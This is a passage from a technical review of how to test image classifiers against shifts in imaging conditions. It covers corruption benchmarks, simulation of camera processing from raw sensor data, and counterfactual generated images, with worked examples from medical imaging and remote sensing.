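Model A has a corruption error of 150/250 = 60% and model B one of 155/250 = 62%, so A looks slightly better. The relative measure counts only the error that blur adds, which is 150 − 5 × 10 = 100 points for A, 155 − 5 × 18 = 65 for B and 250 − 5 × 20 = 150 for the baseline. This gives 67% for A and 43% for B, so B looks better on this measure. Neither score is enough to choose between the models, because A makes fewer mistakes up to severity 3 and B makes fewer beyond it. The buyer also needs to know how much blur the new camera produces.

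The two measures also gave different results on real networks. ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9%, against 43.5% for the older AlexNet, and its corruption error averaged over all 15 effects was 76.7%. But its average relative corruption error was 105.0%, which means that corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's.

A benchmark's average score depends on which corruptions it includes. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) points out that some corruptions overlap, so networks that withstand one tend to withstand the other. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur, so its average may give noise and blur too much weight. A hospital or reserve can avoid this problem by reading the curve separately for each of the changes it has listed.

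### Corruptions for medical images

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) tests classifiers with faults that occur in each type of medical image, rather than with corruptions such as snow and fog, which are irrelevant to radiology. It covers 12 datasets and nine types of imaging. The benchmark adds air bubbles and stain deposits to tissue slides, and speckle, the grainy noise that scattered sound waves produce, to breast ultrasound. To skin images, it adds the dark corners left by a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin.

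The team trained five networks on the original images and measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. The figures are averages over the 12 datasets.

| Network | Original images | Degraded images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 points |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 points |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 points |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 points |
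| Vision transformer | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 points |

DenseNet-121 beat the vision transformer by about one point on the original images and trailed it by nearly 13 on the degraded ones.

Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, criticise MedMNIST-C for its low-resolution images and for using different corruptions for each type of imaging. Their benchmark, MediMeta-C, applies the same seven corruptions to five higher-resolution datasets. They used it to test medical models related to CLIP, with CLIP as the baseline, set at 100.

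These scores compare a model's errors with CLIP's, so they don't show how much accuracy the model loses to corruption. BioMedCLIP scored 372 on retinal photographs, meaning it made about 3.7 times as many errors as CLIP, but it had already made 3.6 times as many on clean images, so corruption explains little of the gap. After Imam and colleagues adapted BioMedCLIP with a small number of clean medical images, it scored 70 on blood cells, well ahead of CLIP. Yet when their figures are converted back to ordinary accuracy, the adapted model drops from about 80% on clean blood-cell images to about 19% under impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values.

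Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, instead made the corruptions more specific. Of their 40 corruptions, 28 are medical, imitating faults of particular equipment, such as the streaks that metal implants cause in CT scans. They tested models that outline organs or lesions and models that answer questions about images, so the results bear only indirectly on classifiers. Nine of the 15 corruptions that most harmed the outlining models were medical, which Cui and colleagues take as a sign that general benchmarks may underestimate the danger. This is weak evidence, because those experiments used only 19 corruptions, so the worst 15 had to include most of them. The medical corruptions did more harm than the general ones on images of the optic disc but usually less on brain MRI.

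### Skin lesions under small changes

Even mild corruption of an image can change a diagnosis. Young, Fernandez and colleagues trained networks to separate melanomas from harmless moles in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2021). The networks did about as well as dermatologists on the usual measures. The team then rotated the test images, flipped them horizontally and altered their brightness and contrast. They set the threshold so that each network matched the dermatologists' sensitivity, and counted the lesions whose classification changed in at least one altered image.

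Depending on the test set, at least one alteration reversed the network's decision for between 6.5% and 22% of lesions. In a set of 101 lesions from a remote dermatology service for US veterans, this happened to 16. A lesion cannot be both a melanoma and a mole, so in each of these cases the network was wrong about either the original or an altered copy. The median change in score was only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that is enough to reverse a decision near the threshold. Trying more alterations would also raise the count, because a single reversal is enough to include a lesion.

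Clinic staff had photographed 79 lesions in the veterans' set more than once in the same visit, for instance from different angles, and 24 of them (30%) received conflicting predictions. At least in this small set, the simulated changes had therefore understated the inconsistency that real variation between photographs would cause for patients. Any clinic can repeat this check without waiting for biopsy results, because when predictions for the same lesion conflict, at least one must be wrong.

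### Satellite images and camera traps

For satellite and aerial images, *REOBench* (2025) simulates cloud, haze, motion blur, sensor noise, compression and geometric changes at graded severities. Cloud is the most obvious gap in many existing test sets. According to *CBEN* (2026), clouds cover around 55% of the Earth's land surface at any given time, yet the datasets it reviews contain only cloud-free optical images. A classifier that maps flooded fields could score well on such a dataset and then have to classify many cloudy images once deployed. Testers can add artificial cloud to clear images and keep the original labels, which would be hard to assign if real cloud hid the ground.

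Digital degradation is less suited to camera-trap images. The main difficulties listed in *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* (2019) include poor lighting, motion blur, and animals that are small, distant, partly hidden or too close to the camera. A filter can darken or blur a picture, but it can't show the same deer from behind or half hidden by bracken. Changing the season or the vegetation would require generated images.

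Darkness and blur also tend to occur together, because a camera needs a longer exposure at night. Most tests apply one effect at a time, as *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* (2022) notes. A reserve worried about night images should apply both, adding the blur before the noise, because movement smears the light before the sensor records it.

### Choosing the severity

The five severity levels in a public benchmark do not correspond to any specific scanner or camera. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) used only the middle level of the standard corruptions, because earlier work had found the first too weak and the fifth too strong. A hospital or reserve would do better to measure the target device.

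To measure noise, the tester records the same still scene twice, for example a radiology test object or an empty clearing on a windless day, and subtracts one image from the other. The standard deviation of the difference, divided by √2, estimates the noise in a single image. The test images already contain some noise, so the tester should add only the missing part:

σ(added) = √(σ(target)² − σ(source)²).

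If the new camera's noise is 5 units on the usual 0–255 brightness scale and the old camera's is 3, the right amount to add is √(25 − 9) = 4 units. The same formula works for blur if both cameras' blur is roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped). If the new camera is less noisy or sharper than the old one, the formula has no solution, and degrading the images cannot imitate the change.

*Dirty Pixels* (2017), an early example of using measured degradation, applied the blur and noise of a Nexus 5 phone camera at light levels from moonlight to indoor lighting to 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In the darkest setting, with the blur found at the edge of the lens, the Inception-v4 network scored almost 60% worse than on the originals. Adding measured noise to a finished image only approximates real degradation, because a real camera processes the noise along with the picture. Simulating that processing from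 raw sensor data is more faithful.

Compression is easier to simulate accurately because the camera and the tester use the same kind of software. If a new camera saves smaller JPEG files, the tester can recompress the old images at the new setting and reproduce the change almost exactly.

Cui and colleagues set severity by how much each effect alters the image, measured with the structural similarity index. The index compares two images' local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when they are identical. A search procedure adjusts each effect until the index falls within a chosen band, from 0.90–0.98 at the mildest level to 0.50–0.59 at the most severe. This makes the levels more consistent across effects, but it doesn't show which level a given scanner will produce. Effects with the same index can also remove different amounts of information. For example, shifting an X-ray slightly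 to one side can lower the index a lot while leaving the whole lung visible.

If the tester guesses too mild a level of degradation, the test will pass a classifier that fails in use. Too severe a level can lead the tester to reject a good classifier, or can make the labels meaningless. For example, if blur erases a small patch of pneumonia, the image is still labeled "pneumonia" but no longer shows any. To guard against this, the tester can ask a radiologist to read a sample of the degraded images. The effect of a blur also depends on the size of the image. A blur 10 pixels wide would wreck an image 224 pixels across, but on an image 2,240 pixels across it shrinks to a single pixel when the software reduces the image to a classifier's input size of 224 pixels.

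### Corruptions used in training

Developers often alter training images to make a network less sensitive to those changes, which is called data augmentation. If they use the same corruptions as the test, the score mostly measures how well the network learned those corruptions and is a poor guide to how it will handle others. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and provide four others, including speckle noise and lens spatter, for use during development.

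Di Salvo and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained without augmentation had a mean AUC of 0.841 on degraded test images. Training on the full set of test corruptions raised it by 0.092. When they left one family of corruptions at a time, such as all the blurs, out of training and tested on that family, the gain fell to 0.040. More than half of the original gain had therefore come from training on the same kinds of corruption used in the test. RandAugment, a general-purpose method not designed for medical images, raised the AUC by about the same amount, 0.039.

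A hospital should therefore ask the developer which effects were in the training data and include at least one in the test that was not. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026), for example, keeps its chest X-ray corruption, a mixture of smoothing and noise, out of training. A network can also fail on effects it was trained on. Young and colleagues' networks were trained on rotated, flipped and brightened images, but their answers still changed when images were altered in these ways.

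### Synthetic and natural shifts

The main objection to corruption testing is that success on altered images may not carry over to real changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined it with 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so the team first removed that advantage. They define effective robustness as

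ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the original test set, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(acc₁) the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same original score achieve. If ordinary models that score 80% on the original set score 70% on the shifted set, and a new model scores 80% and 73%, its effective robustness is 3 points.

Models with high effective robustness to corruptions had little advantage on ImageNetV2, a fresh set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's test set. The correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so one accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Results on the other natural shifts were similar. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural robustness better than the average over all corruptions did, but training on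 them did not make models substantially more robust to natural shifts.

This is strong evidence against using an average corruption score to predict performance at a new site, but weaker evidence against a narrow test. ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in the selection of photographs, so there is little reason to expect resistance to noise to help much. A hospital that wants to know whether a noisier detector will hide faint pneumonia is asking about noise specifically. A noise test is easy to run and exactly repeatable, and a failure at a measured severity points to a specific weakness that the hospital can check on a few real images.

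Agnihotri and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion, that artificial corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real conditions when comparing models. They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, using both artificially degraded images and real pictures taken in bad weather and at night. Average performance across all the corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with performance on the real pictures, though results for individual corruptions varied widely.

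| Artificial effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so an effect's name does not reliably indicate what it tests. The two studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, whereas Taori and colleagues removed the advantage of generally better models. Much of the 0.759 correlation could arise because good models do well on both kinds of image, in which case a test on clean images might have ranked them almost as well. Even a high correlation does not show how much performance a model will lose in real conditions.

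*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) states that its benchmark of degraded medical images does not substitute for external validation or for silent testing where clinicians will use the model. One reason is that degrading an image usually leaves its shortcuts in place. Moderate blur would leave the metal tokens in Zech and colleagues' X-rays recognisable, so a pneumonia classifier could pass the test by relying on them.

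## Simulating a different camera from raw sensor data

A camera's sensor records raw data, one brightness reading per pixel, and image signal processing (ISP) turns those readings into a viewable picture. Two cameras with different processing can make different pictures from the same readings. A laboratory with raw data from its current microscope can run them through the processing of the microscope it plans to buy and test its classifier on the results. As in corruption testing, the labels stay the same, but the change occurs in the processing step, as it would in a real camera. Oala and colleagues call this drift synthesis. They also used raw data to search for camera settings that worsen a classifier's performance and to train the processing and the classifier together.

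### From sensor readings to a picture

Most colour sensors sit behind a mosaic of red, green and blue filters called a Bayer pattern, so each pixel measures only one colour. Oala and colleagues model the processing that follows as seven steps.

| Step | Purpose | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Black level correction | Removes the reading the sensor gives in darkness | Subtract a constant |
| Demosaicing | Estimates the two colours each pixel did not measure | Interpolate from neighbouring pixels |
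| White balance | Makes white objects look white | Multiply each colour by its own factor |
| Colour correction | Adjusts hue and saturation | Multiply the three colours by a 3 × 3 matrix |
| Sharpening | Makes edges crisper | For example, 5 × the pixel minus its four neighbours |
| Denoising | Smooths out random speckle | Gaussian blur or a median of nearby pixels |
| Gamma correction | Brightens dark tones | Raise each value to the power 1/γ, typically with γ = 2.2 |

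Suppose a green reading is 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the black level is 0.02. Subtracting the black level leaves 0.25. If the middle steps don't change this value, gamma correction turns it into 0.25^(1/2.2) ≈ 0.53, so a quarter of the maximum light appears as about half the maximum brightness.

Manufacturers choose different methods for these steps, put them in a different order or add others, such as compression.

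### Physically faithful images

Write x for a raw image and Φ for the whole chain, so that the finished image is v = Φ(x). Let Φ̃ be another camera's chain and 𝒳 the set of possible raw images. Oala and colleagues call a test image ṽ physically faithful to the other camera if

ṽ ∈ Φ̃[𝒳],

meaning that the other camera's chain could have produced it from some raw image.

Noise added to a finished image may fail this condition because real noise starts at the sensor and passes through every step. Demosaicing uses each reading to estimate colours at neighbouring pixels, so a reading that is too high by chance spreads into a small coloured blotch. Sharpening then enlarges the error. The formula in the table raises the standard deviation of independent errors from σ to σ√(5² + 4) ≈ 5.4σ, before denoising reduces it again. Gamma correction magnifies errors in the shadows, where its curve is steepest.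 An error at a brightness of 0.01 grows about eight times as much as one at 0.5.

A typical noise corruption instead adds an independent random number to each colour value of each pixel. The processing chain calculates three colour values per pixel from one sensor reading per pixel, so the values depend on one another, and independent noise almost always breaks that dependence.

The condition doesn't measure how realistic an image is. An image that differs from a camera's output by one rounding error fails it, although a classifier would probably treat the two alike. Images from a chain that no manufacturer uses are still faithful to that chain, so a faithful test image can be irrelevant to the site where the classifier will be used.

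### Twelve ways to process the same readings

Oala and colleagues collected two sets of raw images because they knew of no public set that was both labelled and scientifically calibrated. Raw-Microscopy contains 940 images of white blood cells in nine classes, from commercial slides of healthy people's blood. The team photographed each cell through blue, green and red filters in turn, then kept one colour per pixel to imitate a Bayer sensor. Raw-Drone contains 548 tiles cut from 12 drone photographs. It is used for segmentation, in which a network marks the pixels that belong to cars. The network is scored by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the predicted and true car areas divided by the number in either.

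The team built twelve chains by combining three demosaicing methods (bilinear, Malvar and Menon), two sharpening methods (a simple filter and unsharp masking) and two denoising methods (median and Gaussian). They trained the same network separately on the output of each chain, then tested each trained version on images from all twelve. For comparison, they also applied ten of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions at medium severity, leaving out effects unrelated to camera processing, such as fog and snow.

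| Task | Processing as in training | Changed processing | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (accuracy) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Cars (IoU) | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Corruptions reduced accuracy on the blood cells by 27 percentage points, while changes in processing reduced it by only two. The exact gap is uncertain, because the paper's ranking table implies averages under corruption of about 0.6 for the cells and 0.53 for the cars. The gap also depends on the severity of the corruptions, which Oala and colleagues did not match to the changes in processing. They acknowledge that a like-for-like comparison is impossible.

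The changes in processing were fairly mild, because all twelve chains had the same black level, white balance, colour matrix and gamma, any of which can differ between real cameras. A real change of camera could easily lower a classifier's score by more than two points.

An average can also hide larger losses on individual chains. Several of the cell classifiers did much worse on one chain, which combined Malvar demosaicing, the simple sharpening filter and median denoising. Even when accuracy stays the same, some patients can receive a different result, because new errors can be balanced by corrections elsewhere. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) put raw photographs through different ISPs and reported 14% instability, a measure of how often a classifier is right about one version of a photograph and wrong about another.

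### Choosing between models

Different networks scored best on the two kinds of test. The table lists the top three for each kind, with their average scores, and identifies each network by how its training images were processed.

| Task | Best under changed processing | Best under corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Malvar, filter, median (0.83) | Bilinear, unsharp, median (0.63) |
| | Malvar, unsharp, median (0.83) | Menon, filter, median (0.63) |
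| | Malvar, unsharp, Gaussian (0.82) | Bilinear, unsharp, Gaussian (0.62) |
| Cars | Malvar, unsharp, Gaussian (0.68) | Malvar, filter, Gaussian (0.60) |
| | Bilinear, filter, Gaussian (0.68) | Bilinear, filter, Gaussian (0.57) |
| | Bilinear, filter, median (0.67) | Menon, filter, Gaussian (0.57) |

For the blood cells, no network places in the top three of both rankings, and for the cars, only one does. Oala and colleagues conclude that physically unfaithful tests can lead a developer to choose the wrong model.

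The networks' ranking by corruption score had a correlation of only about 0.12 with their ranking under changed processing for the cells, and 0.24 for the cars, so the corruption scores were a poor guide to performance under changed processing. But the cell networks were almost tied, with averages between 0.79 and 0.83 under changed processing, and two unrelated rankings of twelve networks would have no overlap in their top three 38% of the time. A network should also do best on the processing it was trained on, yet this happened for only three of the twelve chains with blood cells and five with cars. Much of the ranking may therefore be due to chance differences between training runs.

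Choosing a network by its corruption score would also have reduced performance only slightly. On the cells under changed processing, the network that ranked first under corruptions scored 0.81, while the best network scored 0.83. For the cars, the scores were 0.66 and 0.68. The experiment compares twelve copies of one design, so it doesn't show whether the tests would also rank more varied designs differently.

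### Searching for harmful camera settings

Testing twelve chains gives no information about settings that none of them uses. To search more widely, Oala and colleagues wrote a version of the chain in which every step is differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how a small change in each setting would alter the classifier's loss. In the paper's formulas, this chain has 78 adjustable numbers, including the individual weights of its sharpening and denoising filters. Trying just three values of each, in every combination, would take more than 10³⁷ runs. The search instead follows the gradient, repeatedly changing the settings in the direction that most improves its objective. It minimises

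λ‖V − Ṽ‖² − L(Ṽ, Y),

where V are the images under the original settings, Ṽ the same images under the altered settings, Y the correct labels and L the classifier's loss. The minus sign rewards settings that cause errors. The first term penalises large changes to the images, and λ determines how heavily.

Suppose one group of settings changes the images by a squared distance of 1 and raises the loss to 2, while another changes them by 4 and raises it to 2.5. With λ = 0.5, the objective is −1.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second, so the search selects the smaller change. With λ = 0.1, the values are −1.9 and −2.1, so it selects the larger change.

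The altered settings apply to every image, as they would after a software update or a change of camera. The search therefore differs from an attack that uses noise designed separately for each image to fool the classifier.

For the blood cells, changing all the settings together did the most damage. Among individual steps, changes to black level correction and denoising did the most damage when λ was low. In one comparison, altering the Gaussian blur used for denoising changed the images almost twice as much as altering the black level, but reduced accuracy by about a third less. Altering the sharpening filter also changed the images, but didn't reduce accuracy. The segmentation network's performance fell less than the cell classifier's.

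The paper doesn't explain why the black level mattered so much, but gamma correction may be part of the reason. If the black level is 0.01 too low, every reading comes out 0.01 too high. On the usual 0–255 scale, this moves a dark pixel with a true value of 0.02 from 43 to 52 after gamma correction, but a bright one at 0.80 only from 230 to 232. White balance also multiplies the error by a different factor for each colour, which tints the shadows. In a stained blood smear, the darkest areas are usually the cell nuclei, whose shape and colour help to identify the cell. A blur mainly affects edges and fine texture, so it can change many pixels without hiding these features. As with corruptions, the size of the change to an image doesn't reliably predict how much harm it does.

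Oala and colleagues suggest that a developer who licenses a classifier could run this search and tell the buyer which settings not to change. The developer could set limits by varying each sensitive setting in small steps and recording where accuracy falls below the pass mark. The developer might then tell a laboratory that it can use any sharpening strength in the tested range and vary the black level by a stated amount, but can't use a particular denoising mode. If the microscope stores its settings in the image file, software could withhold the classifier's output when a setting is outside the limits.

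Such a list would be incomplete, because a gradient search can settle on one harmful combination and miss a worse one. Failing to find a problem therefore doesn't prove that the classifier is safe. The search may also reshape the denoising filter into a form that no manufacturer would use, because the objective limits only the total change to the image. A tester should compare the harmful settings with those of real devices before rejecting a classifier because of them.

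### Training the processing with the classifier

A differentiable chain also lets a developer adjust the processing to suit the classifier. Oala and colleagues trained both together on the blood cells and compared this with training the classifier alone. Validation accuracy, averaged over the whole of training, was 0.75 with adjustable processing and 0.54 with fixed processing on dim images, and 0.78 and 0.67 on bright ones. These averages show faster and steadier learning, but not necessarily a better final classifier. For the cars, adjustable processing made no difference on dim images and raised the average IoU from 0.71 to 0.74 on bright ones. The adjusted processing sometimes left visible artefacts that helped the network but would bother a person reading the slide. Training on almost unprocessed raw data averaged 0.75 for the cells. The older *ISP4ML* (2019) favours keeping some processing,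 which improved accuracy by an average of 7.0% across a range of small networks and reduced the accuracy lost between sensors. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) adapts networks pre-trained on ordinary pictures to raw images, so developers don't have to start again. Both *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) and *FreqAdapt* (2026) describe many learned processing networks as too large and computationally demanding for practical use.

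### When processing becomes a shortcut

In the twelve-chain experiment, every image in a given training set was processed the same way, so the processing gave the network no clue to the cell type. But when training data come from several hospitals, the hospital with more disease may also sharpen its images more. The network can then learn to use sharpening as a shortcut for predicting disease, and a change in sharpening could harm its performance much more than in Oala and colleagues' results.

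Networks can detect such differences. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders, the networks that turn images into numerical summaries for classifiers to use. From the summary alone, a simple classifier could often identify how an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized. Even with 95% of the photograph hidden, it could predict which of nine manufacturers made the camera with better accuracy than chance (11%). Accuracy exceeded 20% for every vision-language model (the type that includes CLIP) and 30% for some.

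Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, then tested where this sensitivity comes from. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings and varied the probability that an image received its class's setting rather than a random one. As this probability rose, the processing interfered more with the network's recognition of objects. When it was high, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images with the same link between class and compression. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia cohorts showed this pattern too.

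The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and camera make, though the team had linked neither to the classes. So a network that learns to use one trace of processing may also react to others. Adding colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion to the training greatly reduced this sensitivity on ordinary ImageNet images.

A tester can check for this shortcut directly by putting the same raw image through both hospitals' processing and comparing the classifier's scores. The patient and the sensor readings are identical, so only the processing can have caused a difference. If images consistently score higher when they are processed like those from the hospital with more disease, the classifier is probably relying on the processing to predict disease.

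### Obtaining the raw data and the other camera's processing

Drift synthesis needs labelled raw images and enough knowledge of the other device's processing to reproduce it. Many microscopes, drones and phones can save raw data, but most archives contain only processed images. A nature reserve whose camera traps save only JPEG files can't recover the original sensor readings exactly, because processing and compression discard information.

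When raw data are missing, software can estimate them from processed images. *Edit aware RAW reconstruction* (2026) trains reconstruction networks with randomly varied processing settings, so that the recovered raw image still looks right when processed with different settings. This improved the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the finished images by up to 1.5–2 decibels, equivalent to cutting the mean squared error by about 29–37%. Such estimates may be good enough for a rough test, but Oala and colleagues exclude them from their method because the estimates are not physically faithful.

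The other device's processing may be harder to obtain than the raw data. According to *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025), hardware ISPs are typically proprietary and have few user-adjustable settings. Phone processing may also vary with the scene, and phones of the same model can contain different ISPs. A fixed chain of seven steps can't reproduce a camera that adapts its processing to the scene, for example by denoising faces differently from leaves.

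If the new device can save both raw and finished versions of a picture, the tester can estimate the device's processing by adjusting the simulated chain until it turns the raw version into the finished one. The tester should then check the chain on pairs that weren't used for fitting, including dark and brightly coloured scenes. Without such pairs or the manufacturer's help, the tester can try a range of plausible settings but can't claim to have simulated that particular device.

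The seven-step chain also applies only to optical colour cameras. It could suit slide scanners, endoscopes and drones, but the hospital in the earlier pneumonia example would need a separate model of X-ray processing, which Oala and colleagues did not build.

### Lens, exposure and sensor

Changing how raw data is processed does not change the lens, the sensor or the scene. A new microscope may have a sharper lens and different colour filters, which affect the light before the image signal processor receives any data. Oala and colleagues' processing chain does not model these differences. It also cannot produce images of sicker patients, rarer cell types or an animal that was absent from the original photographs.

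Some of the same researchers have extended the approach to optics. *Physical Data Models in Machine Learning Imaging*, by Aversa, Oala and colleagues, starts from raw drone images and simulates what a satellite would record, using the satellite's optical setup, motion and calibrated sensor properties. Deutsch, Moënne-Loccoz and colleagues (2026) built a differentiable camera model of both optical effects and processing, but they use it to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes rather than to test classifiers.

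Exposure changes and sensor noise are easier to simulate. *RawVLA* (2026), a robotics paper, alters the raw signal before processing. To simulate a change of E exposure steps, it multiplies each reading by 2^E and cuts off any value above the sensor's maximum. If E = 1 and the maximum is 1, readings of 0.6 and 0.8 both become 1, and no later step can restore the difference between them. Simply rescaling the values of a finished picture to brighten it would not reproduce this loss.

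Images taken in dim light are noisy because photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count has a standard deviation of √N, so the relative error is 1/√N, which is 1% at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. The camera's electronics add noise that doesn't depend on the light. Brightening a dark picture in processing amplifies the noise along with the signal. A reserve with raw night images could use this noise model to test how well its muntjac classifier would work with a shorter exposure.

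### How strong the evidence is

Oala and colleagues' data are enough to demonstrate the method but too limited to predict performance in a clinic. The microscopy set has only eight images of band neutrophils and 18 of basophils, both types of white blood cell. All the slides came from one source, one specialist labelled them, and none of the donors had a known blood disease. The team split the drone tiles at random, so leakage between neighbouring tiles probably made the scores too high.

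Four of the 13 authors worked for Dotphoton, an imaging company that funded the drone images and would benefit from wider use of raw data. The team published its code and data, but no independent group appears to have repeated the experiments.

The largest gap is that the experiments did not use a real second camera. They show how the networks respond to simulated processing, but not whether the simulation predicts what would happen on another laboratory's microscope. *ISP4ML* made a related check by comparing training results from simulated raw images with results from raw images captured in a laboratory. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects or scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. A laboratory could similarly photograph a few dozen slides on its old and new microscopes, then compare the classifier's predictions on the simulated and real images. If the predictions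 differ, the lens or sensor may matter more than the processing, or the processing may be simulated incorrectly.

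## Testing on generated images of the new conditions

A generative model is a network that produces images. After training on X-rays from two scanners, it can turn a labelled X-ray from one into an estimate of how the same patient's X-ray would have looked on the other. The result is called a counterfactual image, a version of a real image with one attribute changed and the rest kept as far as possible. The tester keeps the original label and runs the classifier on the new image. Counterfactuals can represent changes that simulated camera processing can't, such as a different X-ray detector or a patient of the other sex. However, they aren't guaranteed to be physically accurate, so the tester has to check that the generator changed the intended attribute and nothing else.

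### Making a counterfactual image

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, describe the usual procedure, which comes from the theory of causal inference:

1. Infer the latent variables. An encoder network takes the image and its known attributes, such as the scanner, and estimates a set of numbers that describe everything else in the image, ideally including the patient's anatomy.
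2. Change one attribute, for instance from scanner A to scanner B.
3. Decode. A second network turns the same latent variables and the new attribute back into an image.

If the original image is x = g(u, a), where u represents the latent variables and a the attributes, the counterfactual is x* = g(u, a*), which changes the attributes to a* and keeps u the same. For example, if a pixel's brightness is u + 10 on scanner A and u + 25 on scanner B, a reading of 70 on A means u = 60, so the counterfactual reading on B is 85.

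A real generator has to learn such rules from data. In one common design, the variational autoencoder, training rewards accurate reconstruction of each image but limits how much information the latent variables carry. This encourages the decoder to use the scanner attribute to reproduce the scanner's effect on the image.

### Assumptions about cause and anatomy

The generator usually learns from different patients on each scanner, so it never sees how the same patient would look on both. Suppose a pixel's brightness follows a bell curve with a mean of 70 on scanner A and 85 on scanner B, with the same spread. Adding 15 to every reading turns the first distribution into the second, but so does subtracting every reading from 155. The two rules fit the data equally well, yet the first turns a reading of 75 into 90 and the second turns it into 80. The second rule also swaps light and dark tissue.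 As Monteiro and colleagues explain, data alone can't identify the true causal model. A network is unlikely to learn a rule this odd, but it could make subtler errors of the same kind. Imaging the same test objects on both scanners would expose some of these errors.

The method also assumes that the tester knows what causes what. A generator that learns the difference between two scanners' images will also learn any difference between their patients. If one scanner serves sicker patients, the generator may treat faint signs of disease as part of how that scanner's images look. The tester should therefore compare the two groups' ages, diagnoses and wards before training. If the groups differ, Monteiro and colleagues suggest resampling the images so that the attributes are no longer linked.

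They also propose three measurements of the generator's output:

- Composition: if the attribute stays the same, the generator should return the original image.
- Effectiveness: if the attribute changes, the new image should show the new value. A separate classifier usually judges this.
- Reversibility: changing the attribute and then changing it back should restore the original.

A good generator must pass these three tests, but a bad one can pass them too. The rule that subtracts readings from 155 passes all three, since applying it twice restores every reading. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returns the original image is useless but scores perfectly on composition and reversibility. Such a model fails only on effectiveness, which *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) calls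 the hardest of the three to measure without bias. The separate classifier used to measure effectiveness may rely on a shortcut of its own, such as recognising a scanner by its text markers.

### Predicted and real changes in X-rays and mammograms

*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that counterfactual testing works. It compares classifiers' scores on generated images with their scores on real images from the group the generated images were meant to represent.

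For chest X-rays, the team used PadChest, a public collection of over 160,000 images, and trained classifiers to detect pneumonia. They trained each classifier only on images from one manufacturer's scanners (Philips or IDC) or from patients of one recorded sex, then tested it on the other group. They also combined the two changes, for example by training on men scanned with Philips machines and testing on women scanned with IDC machines. For mammograms, they used EMBED, which has over 290,000 images. They trained classifiers on images from one scanner model to sort breasts into four density categories, then tested them on images from three other models.

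The team trained three network designs (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer) three times each, with different random seeds. A separate layered variational autoencoder generated the counterfactuals for each dataset. These autoencoders were trained on images labelled by scanner, and for X-rays also by the patient's sex, but not by pneumonia or breast density.

The X-ray score was average precision, which summarises the trade-off between PPV and sensitivity across all thresholds and depends on prevalence. Pneumonia appeared in 6.1% of the test images from one manufacturer and 2.0% of those from the other, so a fair comparison needed real test sets with the same class mix. The team drew real images from the target group to match the original test set in pneumonia status and age, and gave the counterfactual set the same size and class mix. For mammograms, they matched breast density.

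They then measured how much each classifier's score changed on the counterfactual images and on the real ones. For comparison, they applied five classical perturbations, such as blur and a contrast change, to the original images. The table gives two measures of agreement between the predicted and real changes. Pearson's r measures how closely they follow a straight line. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

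| Change | r, counterfactual | r, best classical | τ, counterfactual | τ, best classical | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.36 or less | 83% |
| Scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | lower | 96% |

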